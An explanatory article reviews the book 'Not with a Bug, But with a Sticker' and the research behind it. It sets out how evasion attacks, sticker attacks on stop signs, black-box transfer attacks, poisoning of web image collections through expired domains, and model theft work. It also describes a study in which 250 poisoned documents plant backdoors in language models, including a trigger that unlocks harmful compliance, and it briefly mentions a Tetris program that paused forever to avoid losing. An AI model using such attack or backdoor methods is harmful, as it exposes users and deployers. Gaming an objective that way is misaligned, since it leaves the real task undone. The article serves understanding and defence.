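# "Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker": the case that every deployed AI system can be attacked

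## What does the book claim, and how was it received?

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, is a book about attacks on machine learning systems. Wiley published it in May 2023, with a foreword by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives a program's rules from examples instead of engineers writing them by hand. The resulting program, called a model, might sort photographs, flag spam or answer questions. Siva Kumar and Anderson argue that people can fool, corrupt and copy such models, often cheaply, and that the companies and governments adopting them have done very little about it.

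The title refers to a stop sign with two odd stickers on it. The first chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, opens in Magnuson Park in Seattle, where a researcher named Ivan Evtimov stands nervously holding the sign and waiting for a car to pass. The stickers would look like graffiti to a passer-by, but they led an image-recognition model to classify the sign as a speed limit. (The sign now belongs to the Science Museum in London, according to the third chapter, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*.) The title plays on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", and it also expresses the book's thesis. Hackers normally look for a bug, a mistake in the code, but the stickers worked even though the code was running just as its programmers had written it.

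Both authors have attacked AI systems for a living. Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Anderson led that team and then joined Robust Intelligence, which sells AI security. Robust Intelligence has a commercial interest in the book, because an executive who finishes it worried about attacks is a likely customer. The company's *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* webinar promoted the book to such executives. The authors give their proceeds from the book to two charities, Black in AI and the Bountiful Children's Foundation.

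### The vocabulary of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. In *AI Security*, an article that includes part of the book's first chapter, Siva Kumar and Anderson distinguish this field, where AI is the target, from "offensive AI", where the attacker uses AI as a tool, as with deepfakes. They illustrate adversarial machine learning with a few everyday scenarios.

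In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained model an input designed to cause an error, called an adversarial example. For instance, a fraudster pays with a cheque that looks to any person like $900, but the bank's machine reads it as $100. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. Someone might plant corrupted photographs on the internet, and if a company trains its face-recognition login on them, anybody with a panda sticker on their forehead can get in. In model theft, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or internal values by sending it queries and recording the answers. In the book's example, a corporation spends millions of dollars on a model and a competitor replicates it for $2,000.

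Whether any of these should worry a particular organisation depends on its threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The cheque fraudster wants to underpay, may know nothing about the bank's software, and can change only the pen strokes, which must still look like $900 to the person taking the cheque. A bank that is safe from him could still be vulnerable to someone who can run a thousand trial cheques through the machine.

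Siva Kumar and Anderson write that researchers, themselves included, have demonstrated all of these scenarios, "or scenarios very much like them", on high-end commercial models. This wording leaves unclear which scenarios someone has carried out in full and which are extrapolations from a narrower experiment.

### Failure with and without an adversary

The book sorts failures by whether anyone intended them. In an unintentional failure, the system goes wrong without being attacked, usually because it has learned something other than what its designers intended. A program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. An experimental US Air Force model trained to detect surface-to-surface missiles reached 90% accuracy, but only about 25% in field testing. The training data had shown missiles only at an oblique angle, and the testers had tried vertical ones. The Air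 Force never deployed the model.

An intentional failure has an adversary behind it. Going back to the Latin *adversus*, Siva Kumar and Anderson define an adversary broadly, as anyone who breaks the assumptions on which the designers built the system. By that definition, the participants in a 2021 workshop by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, were adversaries when they put on exaggerated drag make-up to confuse face recognition. So is a job applicant who types "Harvard" in white letters in the margin of a résumé, where software will find it and a human reader won't. So were the members of a Facebook group who wrote "Moo juice" for ivermectin to get past the moderation system.

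The book's best example of a collective adversary is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from the tweets it received. Microsoft had prepared for individual users who tried to corrupt it, but not for pranksters from Reddit and 4chan who organised to flood it with racist messages. Tay soon began posting racist tweets of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

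The broad definition is useful because it stops designers from imagining only expert hackers. But it also makes "attacks are already happening" rather easy to establish, since even a padded résumé counts as an attack, and it doesn't indicate how much harm follows. The line between the two kinds of failure is also unclear. Directly after Tay, the authors bring up BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that repeated election conspiracies and antisemitic claims in 2022. In their account, nobody had set out to corrupt it, so its failure looks more like the missile detector's than Tay's.

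### The argument, chapter by chapter

The first chapter is about organisations adopting AI before they understand it, and people trusting it outside the narrow task its makers trained it for. One example, recorded in Curtis McHale's page-numbered notes on *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker*, is that none of 415 AI tools for diagnosing COVID was fit for clinical use. David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia, told the authors that a protection for an operating system is acceptable only if an attack on it has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. The authors say attacks on machine learning models succeed about half the time, even against models hardened with the best current methods. That rate is 200 million times higher, but the ratio compares a design standard with a success rate, so it doesn't directly measure how much more weakness we tolerate in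 AI. The chapter also covers attackers' motives, with China as the main example. Three Twitter accounts in a Chinese propaganda campaign beat the spam filter by posting the same caption with different random characters at the end.

The second chapter, *Salt, Tape, and Split-Second Phantoms*, covers crude methods of attack. The artist James Bridle sprinkled two rings of salt on the pavement, a solid line inside a dashed one, and a car with a vision system that Bridle had built drove in and could not drive out. Siva Kumar and colleagues concede that the punchline of their own title story "has a catch", because Evtimov's stickers were specially designed and precisely placed.

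The book's argument becomes general in the third chapter. The main example is a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon after changes too small for people to notice. According to McHale's notes, the book also describes sounds that people hear as static but a smart speaker obeys as a command. The notes also record a claim that much of the book depends on: the building blocks of AI themselves create the conditions for trickery. If that is right, the fault lies in how engineers make models rather than in any one team's carelessness.

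Chapter four, *Here's Something I Found on the Web*, is about data. It starts with an accident in July 2021, when a teenager named Sarah Frank recommended a paid-survey site to her TikTok followers. Two weeks later, a doctoral student at Cornell was trying to work out why 91% of his respondents were female. The chapter then covers careless labelling by low-paid workers, models trained on whatever is on the web (including vampire novels), and people who corrupt data on purpose. According to McHale's notes, an attacker can poison a model by tampering with 0.1% of its data, and more complex models are more vulnerable.

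Chapter five is about defence. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who in 2019 called blocking adversarial examples "such an easy thing to do". They reply that he is quite mistaken, and that if machine learning experts agree on one thing, it is that these inputs are hard to detect and defend against. Keeping a model's workings secret doesn't help much either. McHale summarises page 124 as advice to assume that attackers can compromise any model in a product, whatever its protections.

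In the sixth chapter, Siva Kumar and colleagues examine why firms don't fix these vulnerabilities. They begin with JASON, a secretive group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, and move on to economics and law. Companies compete on features at the expense of security. Defences can also protect some groups better than others. McHale notes an example in which a supposedly good defence worked for 70% of white men's faces and 17% of Black women's. The last chapter, *The Big One*, draws a parallel with L0pht, seven Boston hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within half an hour.

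### Three claims that run together

The book and its publicity slide between three propositions that need quite different evidence.

1. Every model has inputs that make it fail.
2. An outsider with modest means can find those inputs.
3. Attacks of this kind are the most significant risk to the AI systems now in use.

The authors vary in how broadly they state their claim. They write that "AI systems can be hacked" in the introduction and that "most AI systems are sitting ducks" in the first chapter. The claim that adversaries can manipulate "any AI system — from Alexa to Tesla" appears in Literary Portland's event listing *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar & Hyrum Anderson* (2023), though the advice on page 124 of the book comes close to it.

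It is less clear than the title suggests that an attacker needs only modest means. Siva Kumar and Anderson call attacking AI "comically trivial", but they also say that many attacks require sophisticated knowledge. In an interview on Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), a podcast with a Microsoft host, Siva Kumar said that an attacker needs to know "virtually nothing" about a model's internals. He gave the example of Nicolas Papernot, now a professor at the University of Toronto, who learned machine learning from YouTube videos as a graduate student and went on to defeat some of the best systems of the day. Papernot's success is a problem for anyone who relies on keeping a model secret. But a person can know nothing about the inside of one model and a great deal about models in general, as Papernot soon did. His example is evidence that an able student can attack AI systems, but not that anyone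 with a sticker can.

The strongest claims about how this risk ranks come from the publisher. The description on O'Reilly's *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* page refers to "the single greatest threat faced by AI" and "the most significant risk to currently deployed" systems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not With A Bug, But With A Sticker* (2023), a notice for a Harvard talk by Siva Kumar, attributes the second phrase to the authors, but much of its text matches the publisher's description, so it is weak evidence that the wording is theirs. Both pages also describe the risk as "cybersecurity threats", a category that would include an ordinary stolen password. In their own article, the authors say that AI systems are "significantly at risk" and call these attacks "nascent".

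They expect attacks because vulnerabilities are easy to find and motivated people want to exploit them. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body that reported attacks on commercial systems in 2021. The commission is not an entirely independent source, since Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's own work features in that report, according to his USENIX biography. This evidence supports the conclusion that attacks will happen, but showing that they are the *greatest* risk would require comparing them with the damage AI does when nobody attacks it. Two of the most striking numbers in the first chapter, the missile detector's 25% and the 415 COVID tools, concern AI that failed without being attacked.

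### Reception

The public record is thin and mostly friendly, and much of it comes from people close to the authors. In two of the endorsements printed at the front, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, calls the book "essential reading", and Frank Nagle of Harvard finds it accessible despite the technical detail. In the foreword, Schneier writes that machines can make decisions on a scale for which no society could train enough people. Besides Afternoon Cyber Tea, the authors appeared on another Microsoft podcast, The BlueHat Podcast, in the episode *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker* (2023). Siva Kumar gave the Harvard talk at a centre where he is an affiliate.

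Independent criticism is scarce. McHale, who publishes notes on his reading, took from May to December 2023 to finish the book and rated it "maybe". His sharpest complaint concerns the references. The authors put them on a website instead of in the book. The printed address was dead when he tried it, and the list, once he found it, had no page numbers to connect a source with a statement. "LAZY Authors", he wrote. It's a fair objection to a book that relies so heavily on numbers and anecdotes, and the foreword happens to show why checking matters. There Schneier reckons that Facebook gets about 600,000 updates a second and would need at least 160,000 moderators to spend five seconds on each. At that rate three million people would be busy at any given moment. (600,000 a *minute* would come much closer.)

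McHale reads the book as a case against AI hype. He concludes that the systems are brittle and "not that smart", and after finishing it he no longer wanted to put anything personal into one. The authors didn't intend that reading. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Anderson described himself and Siva Kumar as optimists and said, "We're encouraging people to adopt AI". He compared AI with the internet of 1999, when a 15-year-old could knock Amazon and CNN offline but going online was still the right decision. McHale and the authors agree on nearly all the facts but differ on whether security will catch up with AI as it more or less did with the web. The advice on page 124 to assume compromise whatever the protections, if taken literally, gives some support to McHale's view.

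Anderson also said that the book was "written before the ChatGPT effect". The chatbots in its first chapter are Tay and BlenderBot 3. By the interview in October 2023, he found that the attacks people thought of first were jailbreaks, which push a language model past its makers' intended limits, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

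## How do the attacks work, and what did the experiments show?

The panda photograph in the book's third chapter is the standard introduction to evasion. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced it by adding a faint pattern to an ordinary picture of a panda. They gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and it answered "gibbon". One formula gave them the pattern:

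x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, written as a long list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and x′ is the altered image. The correct label is y, θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training (its parameters), and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction and rate at which J changes as each number in the image changes. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, which is +1 where raising a number increases J and −1 where lowering it does. The formula therefore changes every number in the image by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction increases J. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

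Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear model to explain why such a slight change can matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the total by only about 0.001, but together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. With a million inputs, changes of the same size would raise it by 1,000. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.1 in the 10,000-input example, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

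Designers deliberately make neural networks behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. This design choice is the best support for the book's claim that the building blocks of AI create the conditions for trickery, but it doesn't show that the weakness is unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these changes, and that ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn one.

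The panda example also makes the most damaging attacks seem slightly less visible than they were. In the same paper, a simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. But that attack used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change large enough that a person would notice it, though they could still read the digit easily.

### Stickers on a real sign

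The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the individual pixel values in an image file. Someone attacking a road sign can't do that, and the camera sees the sign from a constantly changing distance and angle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) looked for a pattern that would work despite those changes. They photographed signs under many conditions, added artificial variations, and used an algorithm to search for one pattern that fooled the classifier across the whole collection. A first search showed which areas of the sign the classifier was most sensitive to. A second search confined the pattern to graffiti-like patches in those areas and avoided colours that a printer would reproduce badly.

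The researchers built both classifiers they attacked. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 types of American sign, was 91% accurate. GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7% accurate. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier classified the stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory images | Drive-by frames |
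|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The team took the laboratory images at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, filmed from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit 37% confidence and the stop sign 31%.

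These are high rates for stickers on a real object, but the experiment didn't test any car's own software. The phone only recorded video, and the researchers cropped each image by hand before giving it to the classifier. With looser, partly random cropping, the stickers' success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The researchers also had full access to the classifiers' parameters. The study doesn't support the description in the book's third chapter, previewed on O'Reilly's site, of an attack that "fooled AI systems in autonomous vehicles".

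Critics raised a related objection the same year. A car uses a detector to find a sign in a wide scene before reading it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that existing detectors coped with the altered signs. Evtimov and his co-authors had shared their data with the critics. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) repeated the critics' finding, but Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector called YOLO.

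*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the commercial system in one car on sale, in real driving. One car may not be typical, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent cars (model years 2023 and 2024), all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the cars. Since carmakers keep their software secret, the team designed the stickers on two publicly available models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

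The attacks failed on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. In the other two, they worked on all three runs, both times against the same car's stop sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested academic models. One of the two successes used the method from the stop sign study. That method hid a stop sign from one production car, but it failed on the other car that could read stop signs and on all three that could read speed limits.

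Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is a large part of the reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even after detecting it for only one second and then not at all for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must prevent every possible detection. When the researchers accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

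Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, while the car that two of them fooled had it. The test was also fairly gentle, with three runs per combination at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. It measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car would have stopped.

### Attacking a model from the outside

Wang and colleagues relied on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others too. Without transfer, keeping a model's internals secret would be a decent defence, because an outsider who sees only its answers can't compute the gradient in Goodfellow's formula. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer into a general method. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the answers, and trains a substitute model to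 answer the same way. Because the substitute runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can compute its gradients and use them to make adversarial examples. The attacker then sends these to the target, which tends to make the same mistakes as the substitute.

It is hard to learn enough about the target from a limited number of queries. The substitute learned nothing useful from random noise, so Papernot and colleagues started with a few realistic samples and generated further queries by changing them in the directions that most affected the substitute's output. This helped them trace the target's boundaries between classes.

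They first attacked a classifier for handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, an online machine learning service. In one run they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and expanded the set to 6,400 labelled samples. The resulting substitute model was only 67% accurate, but the target still misread 78.72% of the examples made with it. When they started with 150 digits from a standard test collection, the rate rose to 84.24%. They repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% of the examples after 800 queries, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), also covers transfer between different types of model, which mattered here because the team didn't know which techniques Amazon and Google were using.

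The term "commercial services" needs qualification. The attacks targeted models that these companies had trained on data the researchers uploaded to their own accounts, not the companies' finished products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes this distinction and attacks Cloud Vision, a ready-made product that Google trained on its own data, rather than the Google service that Papernot attacked. The digit classifier also wasn't an especially strong model. It misclassified about 5% of ordinary digits, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had reported error rates below 1% two years earlier.

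These experiments only partly support Siva Kumar's claim that Papernot brought down some of the most state-of-the-art systems. The story of a student who learned from YouTube is also less simple than it sounds, since Goodfellow was one of Papernot's five co-authors. The central finding holds up, though. Keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't stop an attacker who can query it. But as the four cars showed, the attack may not transfer well to a complete product.

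### Corrupting the training data

Poisoning attacks change what a model learns, while evasion attacks leave the model as it is. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was unusually exposed to poisoning because it never stopped training. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, pranksters quickly discovered that Tay reused language from earlier conversations. They could therefore see whether their tweets were having an effect, and they needed no mathematics.

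Most models don't learn from the public in this way. Developers train them on a fixed collection of data before release, so an attacker has to get bad material into the collection before training. Anderson was one of the researchers who worked out what this would cost, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). They examined ten large image collections, which maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses with captions or names attached. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can decide which images later downloaders receive.

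For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. To test the effect of such control, the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the label the attacker wanted. In a second test, more than 90% of attempts got a chosen image classified as not safe for work.

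The researchers bought some of the expired domains and returned an error message to every image request, so they poisoned no data outside their laboratory. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with. They also searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already used this attack and found none. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten collections adopted a check that reveals whether an image has changed.

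Siva Kumar was mistaken when he said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that Anderson and his colleagues had shown that "it only takes 60 bucks to poison the common crawl dataset". The $60 figure is for part of an image collection, while Common Crawl is a regularly updated archive of web pages, widely used to train language models. Common Crawl distributes stored copies, so buying a domain later wouldn't change the pages it had already saved. Carlini and colleagues say Common Crawl may be vulnerable to a second attack, which depends on timing. They demonstrated the idea with Wikipedia, whose official snapshots follow a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in the saved copy, even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later.

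Siva Kumar's other example in the interview was an accident. Unity, a games software company, trained a model on bad data and, by his account, lost millions of dollars because it had to throw the model away and build another. Poisoning worries companies, even though deliberate cases are hard to find, because the only reliable remedy may be to rebuild the model.

The book's figure for how much training data an attacker must corrupt, in McHale's notes on page 102, is 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that had already worked with 0.001%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) then found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of between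 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each with a normal passage followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. That is around 600 times less than the book's figure of 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The difference matters in practice because one person could plausibly write 250 web pages.

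These experiments partly support another claim that McHale records from the book, that more complex models are more vulnerable to poisoning. The larger models didn't need fewer bad documents than the smaller ones, but they train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

The gibberish backdoor is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because it was easy to measure during training. They got a similar result with a more worrying backdoor when they fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. A trigger then made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers put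 the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside. It is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would still be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### Copying the model

Papernot's substitute was only a tool for attacking the original model and didn't have to be good, but in model theft the copy itself is valuable. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of this theft as low to moderate and notes that a thief can sell a copycat product or practise attacks on the copy before trying them on the original.

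Siva Kumar and Anderson give no source for their example of the $2,000 copy, and the figure's origin is unclear. The closest match appeared a year after the book. In *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and Dvijotham estimated that recovering one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. They did extract the corresponding layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI had kept these layers secret, so this was a real leak, but nobody could run a rival service with a single layer.

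A 2025 experiment comes closer to the book's scenario. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin targeted commercial embedding models, sold by companies such as OpenAI and Cohere, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find related texts. The researchers bought the numbers for a large set of texts and trained their own models to produce the same output. They matched the commercial models' search performance for under $300, far less than the theft in the book cost. But finding relevant texts is a narrow job, and copying a general-purpose chatbot could cost far more.

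## Do defences work, and is every system attackable?

In the book, Siva Kumar and Anderson put the chance of guessing a modern encryption key at about 1 in 10³⁹. They say attacks on operating systems should succeed less than once in 400 million tries, while attacks on hardened machine learning models succeed about half the time, and they place AI security in the "Stone Age" by comparison. The comparison comes from David Evans, whose slides show that the numbers don't all measure the same thing.

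Evans (2017), in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, labelled the odds as the success rate of random guessing. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credits Evans and writes them as powers of two: 2⁻¹²⁸ for encryption, 2⁻³² for computer systems and 2⁻¹ for machine learning. (2⁻³² is about 1 in 4.3 billion, so the book's 400 million may be a slip.)

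Random guessing fairly describes the encryption figure, but not the machine learning one. The attacker who succeeds half the time usually has full access to the model and calculates the most damaging change to each image. Random changes of the same size would succeed much less often. By Evans's label, the book's ratio of 200 million therefore compares random guessing against encryption with a calculated attack on a model.

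The comparison with cryptography is more useful for showing how the two fields' standards differ. On Carlini's slide, cryptographers consider a cipher broken once an attacker's chance of success doubles from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, while a machine learning defence counts as broken only when attacks always succeed.

"Half" also needs updating. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. The attacker may change each colour value in an image by a small fixed amount. These are the best models in their tables, whose newest entries date from 2024:

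| Test images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The attacks make these models misclassify about 21% of the images they normally get right on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 24% on ImageNet. "Roughly half" was accurate for CIFAR-10 in 2018, and it still fits the harder CIFAR-100. The standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in the same tables, which have no defence, score 0% under attack.

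### Why hiding the gradient fails

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so many early defences tried to hide it. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot use a thought experiment to explain why this doesn't work. Suppose a model answers "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts those percentages, so the attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the model's owner makes it answer only "airplane", the attacker can no longer see those shifts, but the model still misclassifies any altered image that it mistook for a cat before. The attacker can find such images using a substitute model, then use them against the original.

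Some designers unintentionally hid the gradient, then mistook the failure of their own test attacks for security. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on a hidden or misleading gradient. One of these, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.13 became 1100000000 and 0.66 became 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Other defences added randomness, or ran the image through so many calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

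To calculate the gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set for an attacker. Thermometer encoding fell to 0% accuracy when used without adversarial training, though its designers had also proposed combining the two.

The review also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that an attacker with no access to the model does better than one with full access. Another is that attacks still fail when the attacker may change the image without limit. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should be able to reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%, so a higher score means the attack was badly run.

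According to McHale's notes on page 118 of the book, people break the latest defences "every time", given some time. That describes those seven defences well, but not adversarial training. The best adversarially trained model in the review kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

### What adversarial training buys and costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process:

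min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

The symbols mean the same as in the panda formula, and δ is the change to the image. The inner step searches for the change within the limit ε that increases the error most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image. Repeating this over the whole training set trains the model on strong attacks against every image and teaches it to classify each one correctly.

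Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They used 300 million synthetic images to train the CIFAR-10 model at the top of the table. That model gets about 94% of ordinary images right, whereas the best undefended models get nearly all of them right. If every mistake does the same harm, these figures imply that the defence reduces total harm only when more than about 8% of the images are attacks. Few systems face such a high proportion, although a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

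Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against one kind of change gives only limited resistance to others. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22% and 39% correctly. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of image damage, but poor accuracy in fog is a serious problem for a car's vision system.

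An average can also hide unequal protection between groups. In the book's example, a defence protected 70% of white men's faces but only 17% of Black women's. If nine in ten test faces belonged to white men and the rest to Black women, the overall score would be about 65%, which looks respectable. McHale's notes don't name the study or the type of defence, so the example is a good reason for buyers to ask for results by group, but weak evidence that every defence has a gap this large.

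Larger models and more data improve accuracy under attack, but Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. They estimate that reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Better methods could shorten that time.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changes what the picture appears to show. In a small study, people also misread about 10% of the attacked images for this reason; one horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. The best model gets 26% of attacked images wrong, so the gap between it and people is perhaps 16 percentage points.

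### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing is the best counterexample to the idea that someone eventually breaks every defence. Cohen and colleagues developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, labels them all with an ordinary classifier, and uses the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

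How far an attacker can move the image without changing the answer depends on the strength of the noise, σ, and on how decisive the vote is. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the guaranteed radius is:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 2.326 for 0.99 and −2.326 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, R is (0.5/2)(2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. *RRISE* (2026) uses the shorter form σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives the same answer here because the two probabilities add to 1. No attack within this radius, whether already known or not yet invented, can change the label.

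The guarantee costs accuracy. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists the share of ImageNet pictures that Cohen's models classified correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
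| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |

The sudden zeros come from the statistics. Cohen's team used 100,000 noisy copies per picture. Even if all of them agree, that sample can't establish a probability above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8 times σ.

A radius of 1.16 is also smaller than it sounds. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 such values. Changing each of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a total of 1.52, so a change like the panda's would fall outside the guarantee. Turning a single pixel from black to white (1.73) or putting a sticker on a sign would too. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has a similarly small guarantee for network data. Its guarantee of 0.05 covers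 changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 per feature if the attacker alters all the features at once.

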